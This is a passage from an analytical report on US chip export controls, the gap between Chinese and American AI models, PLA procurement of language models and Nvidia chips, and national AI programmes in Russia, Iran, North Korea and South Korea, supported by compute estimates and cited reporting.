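A lack of electricity does not explain the gap, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. Cheap power makes weaker chips more affordable to run, but it cannot replace chips that China doesn't have. Data does not explain much of the gap either, because developers in both countries pretrain on largely the same internet data, most of it Western.

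### Good models came out anyway

Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the LiveBench comparison, attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers who tune their models to the hardware they can get. He says the narrowing gap "casts doubt on the long-term stability of US technological supremacy". Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

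Chinese developers have also trained strong models with relatively little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as much. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150.0. American models had first passed 145 only about seven months before Kimi K2 Thinking did.

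This is good evidence that a company can stay within a year of the leaders on far less computing power, but weaker evidence that the controls have failed, for two reasons. Many of the chips got through, and the traces of Blackwells in six Chinese models from 2026 suggest that rental, smuggling or both helped produce the models that critics cite as proof of failure. Chinese companies also trained on answers copied from American models, though how much this helped is in dispute. According to Lin, Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from its design, not from distillation.

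Both objections concern enforcement. If controls with large gaps slowed Chinese developers by a few months, tighter ones might slow them by more. The comparison with Europe is a bigger problem for supporters of the controls. The French company Mistral could buy all the Nvidia chips it could afford, yet its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch's index. Alibaba, which was subject to the controls, had released Qwen3 a week earlier, and that model scored 139.4. One mid-sized French model proves little, but it shows that access to chips is not enough to put a developer ahead.

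### Have the controls helped Chinese chip makers?

Critics also argue that the controls backfire by giving Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Sales of domestic chips have grown, but the controls would have increased China's computing power only if the extra chips from Chinese factories more than made up for the foreign chips China lost, and current projections fall far short of that.

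Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia an overall lead in computing power of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. The Institute for Progress figures for American output and Huawei's imply a smaller lead in 2026, between 43 and 111 to 1. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

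The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that favours keeping the controls, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it computing power it could not match with its own production until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The estimate assumes Beijing would let the chips in. A government that refuses available chips might also have pushed its companies towards Huawei without the controls, though more slowly.

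The stronger form of the argument is about the future. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin, expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but China's industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because software for the domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

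### Training, experiments and serving users

The controls affect different kinds of work differently, and the least visible effects may be the largest.

A single training run is the hardest thing for export controls to prevent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is estimated to have needed only 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and a determined company can find that many. The largest pretraining runs are easier to restrict because they need tens of thousands of chips in constant communication, and Chan says limits on remote access will have a major impact on them. The domestic alternative is much smaller than what is available in America. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

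The controls probably hurt experiments more than final training runs. Final runs take only about a tenth to a quarter of the research computing budgets that outsiders have been able to estimate, and a company with too few chips will cut experiments to protect the final run. It then tries fewer ideas, and its later models are a little worse than they could have been. Post-training also uses far more chips than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power rose from about 5 per cent in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 per cent. If Chinese developers are moving the same way, the controls limit their post-training, which distillation can only partly replace.

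Serving a model to millions of users needs the most chips, but Chinese chips are better suited to serving than to training. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 reads its memory about five times as fast as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and does low-precision arithmetic 17 to 25 times as fast. Generating text depends heavily on memory speed, so Huawei's disadvantage matters less for it than for training.

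Chinese developers may also be short of chips for serving their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have forwarded customers' requests to Claude for this reason, though they may also have wanted better answers or training data. Yet UK AISI found that a long hacking run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised rates. A company short of chips would normally charge more, but China's AI companies are in a price war that Bloomberg Intelligence thinks may keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, so low prices are poor evidence that chips are plentiful.

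### What would have happened without the controls?

No one can compare China's models before and after the controls. BIS issued its first chip rule in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Epoch's series on the gap starts in 2023. A fair comparison would require estimating how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, given their budgets and Beijing's import policy, and how they would have divided those chips between research and serving customers. It would also need to remove the effects of distillation, which might have been less common if chips had been easier to get.

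A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model's ability depends only on how much computing power went into training it, adjusted for better methods. American training runs have grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have halved the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Together they multiply effective computing power by about 14 a year. If both countries learn new methods at the same time, and America has R times as much computing power, the delay is

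delay in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(14).

At the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16:1, this gives a delay of about a year. Each halving of the American advantage shortens the delay by about three months. So if the controls doubled the advantage, from 8:1 to 16:1, they delayed China by about three months, and if they quadrupled it, by about six.

Three million H200s would have raised China's computing power from about 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 7.6 million. By the same formula, that would have advanced its best models by a little over two months. Losing all rented computing, about a third of what Chinese companies can use to train their best models, would set them back slightly under two months. Moonshot expects a far longer delay, which makes sense if it depends on foreign data centres more than the average company does.

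The model predicts a delay of about a year, but the actual delay is shorter, so the model leaves out something that helps followers, such as distillation, published research or putting a larger share of their chips into one model. It also ignores the possibility that better language models speed up research, which would make an early lead grow. The figure of three months per halving is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

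The November rule offers a better test of whether rented computing matters than any calculation. If it does, the large new models of Alibaba and Moonshot, which depend on it most, should be delayed more than their rivals' models after the February 2027 deadline. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, which complicates the comparison. Chan's distinction helps separate the two effects, as he expects those defences to slow smaller updates first and the loss of computing power to delay the next big pretrained models.

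## What have the Chinese military and security services bought and built?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publicly ask suppliers for Nvidia chips and for systems that run on commercial Chinese language models, most often DeepSeek's. Researchers have collected thousands of these requests, which show in some detail what the PLA wants but rarely what it received. No public source shows that a language model has made a Chinese military unit more effective.

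In most documented projects, a contractor or military laboratory installs or adapts a model that a company has already trained. Military researchers also build their own models, but the best-documented one, ChatBIT, started from Meta's weights.

### How CSET collected the requests

The largest collection of procurement documents comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most are purchase announcements, calls for quotations or open tenders. The PLA posts them openly because it wants bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry.

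The researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents for AI-related keywords and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each one was really about AI. The same model translated the documents and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

The researchers counted anything that might support AI as "AI-related", including hardware and data collection, so the 9,000 documents include requests for drones, virtual reality equipment and security cameras. One request, for a base security system, listed more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Many documents are too vague to classify by technique, so the researchers did not count requests that way, and the total does not show how often the PLA asks for language models.

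Outsiders can't easily check CSET's work because the documents are no longer online and CSET omits references to individual ones because they are sensitive. The collection contains no classified purchases.

Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none is for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many cheap systems and expects some to fail. That is plausible, but the public requests would also look small and experimental if the PLA bought its large and sensitive systems in secret.

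### Requests for language models

In April 2026 McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described requests from a period that runs into 2026 and announced a fuller CSET study of the PLA's language-model purchases. In November the US House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security published a joint investigation that cites more requests. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the investigation's findings.

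| Date of request | What the PLA asked for | Model or chips named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer | Nvidia V100 or A100 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| October 2024 | A model for a military office network, which the PLA could adapt | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range, for a unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
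| May 2025 | Computing for radar and infrared modelling | Sixteen Nvidia H100s, DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | A server for simulations | Nvidia H20 | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, question answering, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command system | DeepSeek and Qwen | IANS |
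| Not given | Command and control for a group of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | "Psychological attack" and propaganda systems | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |

#### Sixteen H100s

The May 2025 request came from a PLA research laboratory that wanted to model how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. A language model doesn't calculate how a surface reflects radar, so the laboratory presumably wanted the models to write or operate simulation software.

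Sixteen H100s are far more than the laboratory needed to run the two models. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two of the chips. But sixteen is a sensible number for fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning of the larger model needs about 560 gigabytes, or seven chips, and at 40 per cent utilisation all sixteen could process a billion tokens in about 18 hours.

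Sixteen H100s could not have produced the model. They would take about 31 years to pretrain 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss did for Apertus. The laboratory depended on someone else's pretraining, probably Meta's, since DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight model is almost certainly the version of R1 that DeepSeek distilled into Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

#### Cyber training

A cyber range is a simulated network on which staff practise attack and defence. The Anhui unit wanted one in which DeepSeek would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. The PLA may have advertised one project twice, or several units may be copying a common template. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

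#### Command and propaganda

Many armies are buying software that helps commanders make decisions. CSET's researchers think the PLA also wants it because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. Some of the 2023 and 2024 requests were for systems that would read news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. In another, the PLA wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, which may not involve a language model.

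The propaganda request fits an earlier American assessment. According to Dawn, US intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people online.

#### Why DeepSeek?

DeepSeek appears in PLA tenders far more often than its competitors. In 2025 Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, counted dozens of tenders over six months in its October 2025 report, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Jamestown had access to more tenders than Reuters, which could not verify all of them, according to BusinessWorld.

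Dozens is a small number on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million over six months, though most of those must be for ordinary goods.

PLA researchers value DeepSeek for running on modest hardware, including Huawei's chips. According to a National University of Defense Technology paper cited by Jamestown, DeepSeek's design uses about 40 per cent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems. Another paper Jamestown cites puts DeepSeek at an eighth of GPT-4's size. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's size nor its energy use, so both comparisons must rest on guesses. Some PLA writers doubt that the models are accurate and stable enough for combat.

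Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so a contractor can install them without the company's help or knowledge. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the company works for the PLA.

### Who builds the systems?

According to Jamestown, private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, whose servers run mainly on Huawei processors. The company sells AI hardware to the PLA and to a state-owned space and missile group, in contracts worth tens of millions of yuan (several million dollars).

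State arms makers are adopting DeepSeek too. In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned weapons company, unveiled an autonomous combat-support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance* gives its top speed as 50 kilometres per hour and says other details are secret. It isn't clear what the language model does in the vehicle. A senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

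Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

#### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The House committees devote an annex to Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, and the Cyberspace Force, the PLA branch for cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. They report that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company.

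IANS notes that the report does not describe what the visitors discussed. Zhipu publishes the weights of its main models, so the unit could use them without a visit. It might have wanted help adapting a model or access to an unpublished one, but the visit could also have been a sales meeting. The American government had put Zhipu on the Entity List for its military ties before the visit in August. The joint report's classified annex may contain more.

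#### Police

The evidence on the police comes mainly from articles in Chinese policing journals. Jamestown cites several from 2025 that describe or propose using DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, combine case files, write incident reports and advise officers on the street. The articles tend to promote the technology, and most of the projects were still pilots.

Jamestown also says that police stations mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. This is plausible, but Jamestown cites a book published in 2024, before DeepSeek became widely known and Chinese government bodies began to adopt it. The book can support the related point that local policing in China still relies heavily on manpower.

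The PLA also buys surveillance tools. One request in CSET's collection was for software to screen the online activity of thousands of people across WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and other services, including for gambling and the use of tools that get around censorship. The PLA may have meant to screen its own personnel. Another request was for a system based on a language model to watch the internet for early signs of an epidemic.

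Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had traced a surveillance-camera query to a probable PLA affiliate. Such evidence of a model actually being used is rarer than evidence of requests to buy one.

### Requests for Nvidia chips

The most complete study of chip requests comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. The New York Times reported on it in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (1 June 2026). WireScreen went through 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found more than 500 cases in which PLA units asked for Nvidia chips by name or specification. These units came from nearly every branch and included some that simulate nuclear explosions, plan war games and carry out cyberattacks. The Cyberspace Force bought the most American AI technology of any branch.

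The Wire China reports 540 requests for specific chip models, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800. These requests did not necessarily all break American rules, because Nvidia could sell the A100 to most Chinese customers until 2022 and the A800, like the H800, until October 2023.

The controls did make buying harder. After 2022, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a Cyberspace Force research institute, failed to complete some purchases and had to advertise them again in another form. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, John Costello (2026) estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt. It relaxed some technical requirements and bought through new kinds of companies, including shell companies. Costello traces a network of 374 companies and says that PLA buyers increasingly rented computing power.

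One of CSET's examples, the July 2024 request for supercomputer time, also involved renting. The amount requested is hard to interpret because it is given in core-hours, which measure the work of ordinary processors, and the request only required the supplier to have Nvidia chips available. The November 2026 rule on rented computing covers data centres abroad, so it would not affect such a deal if the supplier's machines are already in China.

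Some of the military's requests for AI chips appear to be for work other than AI. In January 2024 a Beijing unit of the PLA's cyber forces asked for four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of guesses. Costello suggests that the unit might also train an AI system to hack. But hashcat needs only the chips' raw speed, so the simplest explanation is that the unit wanted to crack passwords.

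#### Would the PLA rely on American chips?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. An Nvidia spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that Chinese chip makers can already meet every military need, "with millions to spare". He added that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA's requests specified.

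The size of China's supply of AI chips supports Nvidia's position. By IDC's count, Nvidia's competitors shipped well over a million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. The PLA's stated preferences also support it. Many of the requests in CSET's collection require domestic technology, and the largest contracts that Jamestown describes were for Huawei-based machines.

However, the PLA would have had little reason to keep naming Nvidia's products if domestic chips met all its needs. Reuters found 35 patents, mostly from military universities and similar institutions, that mention the A100, compared with 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend chips. A "domestic" label is also unreliable, because WireScreen found records of Chinese-branded servers containing American chips. Rizzo's figure of 100,000 chips applies to training and serving the largest models, and the PLA laboratory that wanted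 sixteen H100s did not need that many.

The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, notes that the PLA still relies on American AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI and that Huawei and Cambricon still lagged behind, according to UA.News' *US Commission* (2026). The procurement records, however, show a preference for Nvidia in some jobs, which may not amount to dependence.

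### From a request to a result

A request is the first of several stages, and the public evidence gets weaker at each one.

| Stage | Best public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Thousands of published notices | Classified purchases |
| Award | Names of winning bidders | In many cases, the exact products |
| Delivery | Records that suppliers agreed to deliver | Records that anything arrived |
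| Use | Engineers' statements and a few observed users | How many units use the models, and for what |
| Effect | None | Results from exercises or operations |

Contract awards are limited evidence of which chips the military has bought. The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 from buyers linked to the military. The average contract was worth about $250,000, enough to buy seven H100s at their launch price. One partner with 13 employees won a contract to supply a workstation to a unit under the PLA's top research academy for about $12,500, less than the price of a single H100. The records don't show which contracts included Nvidia products, and the one supplier that discussed its military contracts said that none did.

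Counting requests can also exaggerate demand. When the Jiangnan Institute advertised a failed purchase again, it produced a second notice for the same need.

Some of the researchers claim more than their documents support. Costello told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA, although the records do not document final delivery. Probasco and colleagues caution in their February report that requests don't show whether the PLA adopted a working product. In April, McFaul and Bresnick used the same kind of document to support their statement that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models. It very likely is, given the engineers' statements and how easy the models are to download, but the requests don't prove it.

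Pentagon analysts judge that China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for "intelligentised" warfare, the PLA's term for fighting with AI, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*.

### Does slowing Chinese companies slow the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick use the procurement documents to defend export controls. They argue that the PLA adopts commercial models, that Chinese companies train those models with American chips and partly on the outputs of American models, and that slowing the companies will therefore slow the PLA.

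The documents support the claim about adoption well, at least as a statement of what the PLA intends. PLA units have asked for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by March the Anhui unit was already asking for a DeepSeek-based cyber range.

The companies' dependence on American technology is also well documented. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and Unemployment Labs found traces in published weights that point to Nvidia hardware in most leading Chinese models of 2026. Officials have made larger claims with less evidence. According to HSToday, the House Select Committee on China wrote in April 2025 that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of restricted chips.

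*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) mentions one exception, a Zhipu model trained on Chinese chips. But Zhipu's newest readable model carries traces of Nvidia chips, so Bresnick may mean a different one.

The weakest part of the argument is the conclusion that slowing the companies would slow the PLA. A few months' delay to the next DeepSeek model would matter to a unit that needs the best model available, but translating, summarising and drafting don't require one. The models of 2025 can already do this work, and the PLA can keep using their published weights whatever happens to the companies. Bresnick concedes that several military uses, especially image recognition, don't necessarily need advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not stop China's military AI plans across the board.

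Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that because open models reduce the computing power Chinese industry needs to put AI to use, even successful controls on training may not prevent China from gaining an advantage. The same reasoning applies to an army that runs downloaded models on Huawei servers.

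If the controls did hold back Chinese developers, the PLA could also use foreign open weights. ChatBIT's developers did this with LLaMA, and the laboratory that asked for DeepSeek-70B was probably doing the same.

#### Chips for the PLA itself

McFaul and Bresnick also argue that controls keep American chips out of the PLA's own machines. This is difficult because the PLA's orders are so small. If all 540 requests in WireScreen's records had been for sixteen H100s each, the total would be 8,640 chips, or about 0.2 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that China was estimated to have in October 2026. Controls could halve China's supply and still leave plenty of chips for the PLA to buy. Costello's evidence suggests that controls slow the PLA down, raise its costs and force it to accept worse equipment, but fall well short of denying it the chips.

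The calculation covers only public requests. A large secret computing centre would change the result, though it would be hard to equip with smuggled chips and would be an obvious customer for Huawei.

#### Hacking

The argument is strongest for cyber operations, where a better model can complete attacks that a weaker one can't. A PLA unit limited to Chinese models would have been at a disadvantage in July 2026, when Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in joint British and American hacking tests.

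The gap may not last. In the foreword to their joint report, the chairmen of the two House committees cite an American developer's September finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. For this reason, CNAS (2026) argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. It assesses that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

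Bresnick calls the export controls "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". If they delay Chinese developers by a few months, the Pentagon gains about as much time as the PLA typically gives a contractor to deliver a system, which is three to six months.

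## What can other governments build?

Outside the United States and China, a few governments can have a competent language model trained, and almost any government can adapt a published one. None comes close to the leading American models. Russia's best model trails the Chinese ones by about half a year, according to the head of the bank that develops it. South Korea, which can buy Nvidia chips legally, aimed in 2025 for 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best models, and its officials now concede that the goal has become harder to reach.

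Governments call the aim "sovereign AI", a term that covers anything from training a model domestically to running a foreign one on local servers. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, think the term obscures too much, so they ask instead which capabilities a state controls and what that control costs.

### Russia

Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and Russia's largest lender, develops the country's flagship model, GigaChat. According to the developer's page for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, this 2026 version has 432 billion weights, of which 28 billion are active for each token. Kommersant (2026) reported that in September 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, put Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones. If Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones, Russian models are ten to fourteen months behind the American ones. Gref attributed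 Russia's lag to Chinese companies facing no limits on computing power. Moonshot and Z.ai would disagree that they face no limits, but Russia's shortage is certainly worse.

#### Own weights, partly borrowed design

Sberbank's senior vice president Anton Frolov said in an interview summarised by CNews (2026) that the bank trained GigaChat's underlying language model from scratch. He argued that further training of a foreign model often damages its basic knowledge, and that its developer might stop releasing new versions. GigaChat's training data was still partly foreign, because most of the world's written information is in English. As a result, when asked to draw Winnie-the-Pooh, GigaChat may produce Disney's bear instead of the one from the Soviet cartoon.

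Frolov's claim about the weights is believable. *GigaChat Family* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation, credits separate teams with preparing the pretraining data and running the pretraining. The design is less original. The download page for an earlier model, ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct*, includes model code named after DeepSeek, although CNews writes that Sberbank did not use other developers' open architectures. Sberbank could have trained its own weights for a borrowed design, which is common practice.

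A model like this is within reach of a sanctioned country because it uses so few of its weights at a time. If Sberbank trained GigaChat 3.5 on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss did with Apertus, the final run took

6 × (28 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which a thousand H100s could finish in about 73 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The token count is a guess, and failed experiments would add to the total.

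#### Chips

Sberbank relies on stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and Russian products that can't yet compete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. But Gref said in May 2026 that GigaChat was not yet using Chinese processors. Vedomosti's *Греф заявил о планах использовать китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026) reports that the bank had been testing them since September 2025.

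Some of the Western chips that Russian developers use are too new to have been stockpiled before the export controls. When the GigaChat team entered a model in MERA, a Russian benchmark, it listed 32 H100s as its hardware. Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, after the United States had imposed broad export controls on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. So either the chips reached Russia through intermediaries or the team used machines in another country.

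Russia will be slow to replace the chips restricted by export controls. Russian buyers have to wait behind ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Huawei's chips, and Russia's own chip makers aim to reach the 65-nanometre generation by 2030, roughly 25 years after the leading manufacturers did.

The war also limits what Russia can build. SITA's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*, a Slovak agency report based on The Moscow Times, puts Russia's data-centre capacity at 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Yandex and Sberbank sites that make up about 11 per cent of the Russian total. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that many specialists have emigrated and that officials are considering sheltering data centres in old mines and quarries.

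#### How good is GigaChat?

Most of the published scores come from Sberbank. Its own tests put GigaChat 3.5 almost level with DeepSeek V3.2.

| Test | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| General tasks in Russian (MERA) | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Factual questions in Russian (RubQ) | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.6 | 44.8 |
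| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Average of 15 tests | 60.1 | 61.0 |

GigaChat does best in Russian and worst at long technical tasks, which matter most for cyber operations. The finished assistant also looks better than it should because Sberbank compared it only with DeepSeek V3.2. The newer V4 Flash was already available, since Sberbank used V4 Flash as a comparison for its pretrained model.

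In November 2026 Sberbank presented GigaChat 4 and, again based on its own tests, placed it in the leading group with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, according to ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*. Sberbank has published the model, so outsiders can check this claim. Earlier that year, MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) listed a score of 0.361 out of 1 on a set of programming tasks, but the team submitted that result itself.

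#### What the Russian state wants from it

President Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that only Russian models may serve national security and intelligence, according to tportal's *Rusija kasni za SAD-om i Kinom, ali ne odustaje*. A year later he warned that someone abroad could press a button and make everything stop working, according to Kommersant's *Путин выступил на конференции «Сбера» AI Journey*. He is equally worried about content. A GigaChat developer told The New York Times that the security services watch whether GigaChat's answers fit official "traditional values", and the chatbot declines to give specific examples of opponents' criticism of Putin. The trade site Sostav (2026) reported that a bill the digital ministry presented in March 2026 would require developers to train "sovereign" models inside Russia.

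Many Russian companies still use American and Chinese models despite the policy. The first AI assistant for civil servants on the national software register runs on open-source tools by American developers, including Ollama, according to the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg (2026). Ollama is a program for running models, so this doesn't show whose weights the assistant runs on. Sberbank also offers to build models for friendly governments. Its deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, says these would at first be slower and in some areas less intelligent than American or Chinese ones, but would match local values.

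### Iran and North Korea

Less is publicly known about Iran and North Korea, and calculations of the required compute are a better guide to what they could build than announcements are. In March 2025 the Iranian government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. An Iranian company, Part AI, had already made a Persian model, Dorna, more cheaply by fine-tuning the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Tuning a model of that size on a billion tokens takes one H100 about 33 hours.

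North Korea's clearest known uses of language models involve foreign services. Google reported in January 2025 that North Korean state hackers had used its Gemini model to do research and draft job applications for workers who hide their nationality. The state can use a capable model this way until Google closes the accounts, but it doesn't gain a model of its own.

Either country could run a strong model on a single server. GigaChat 3.5 takes up about 432 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it fits on eight H100s, and Sberbank's instructions are for eight chips. With 64 H100s, a state could pretrain a model of Dorna's size on a trillion tokens in about three weeks. An embargo can do little to stop a country from getting so few chips. It matters more for work that takes thousands of them, such as serving a whole government or training a model that competes with GigaChat.

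### South Korea

South Korea can buy the best chips, has several experienced developers, and has spent more than a year trying to build a world-class model through a competition. The science ministry launched the contest in June 2025 and picked five teams from 15 applicants. It lends the teams government-owned chips and eliminates them in rounds until two remain.

In the second round, which ended in August 2026, the ministry kept teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and cut the startup Motif Technologies (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Motif objected, with some reason. Its Motif 3 had scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry defended how it weighted benchmarks against other criteria. A contest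 meant to spread AI through industry can reasonably reward other things, but dropping the highest scorer is hard to reconcile with a target defined by performance.

None of the teams was near that target. In late November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index, and 95 per cent of that is about 62. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since August, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the change can hardly explain a gap this large.

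#### A second programme

In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the contest's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards" (The Korea Times, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). In October the ministry kept the contest, with two finalists due in February 2027, and added a separate programme for frontier models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) puts the new programme's budget at 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in equity, which participating companies must match. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion is for training data.

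That works out to about $290,000 per chip, roughly four times what the ByteDance project in Malaysia cost per Blackwell chip. The money must therefore cover much more than chips, or the ministry is counting larger units. The chips would be enough for a serious attempt. Even if each Vera Rubin chip were only as fast as a B200, from the Blackwell generation it succeeds, 10,000 of them could finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier worked case in about 130 days. That run would use a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

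Vice minister Ryu Je-myung traced the change of plan to Anthropic's Mythos, saying the gap had widened since it appeared in April. He asked critics, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Bae defends the older contest by arguing that industry doesn't always need a giant model and often needs one that is cheap, fast, secure or specialised. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University replies that users may prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

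#### What counts as training from scratch?

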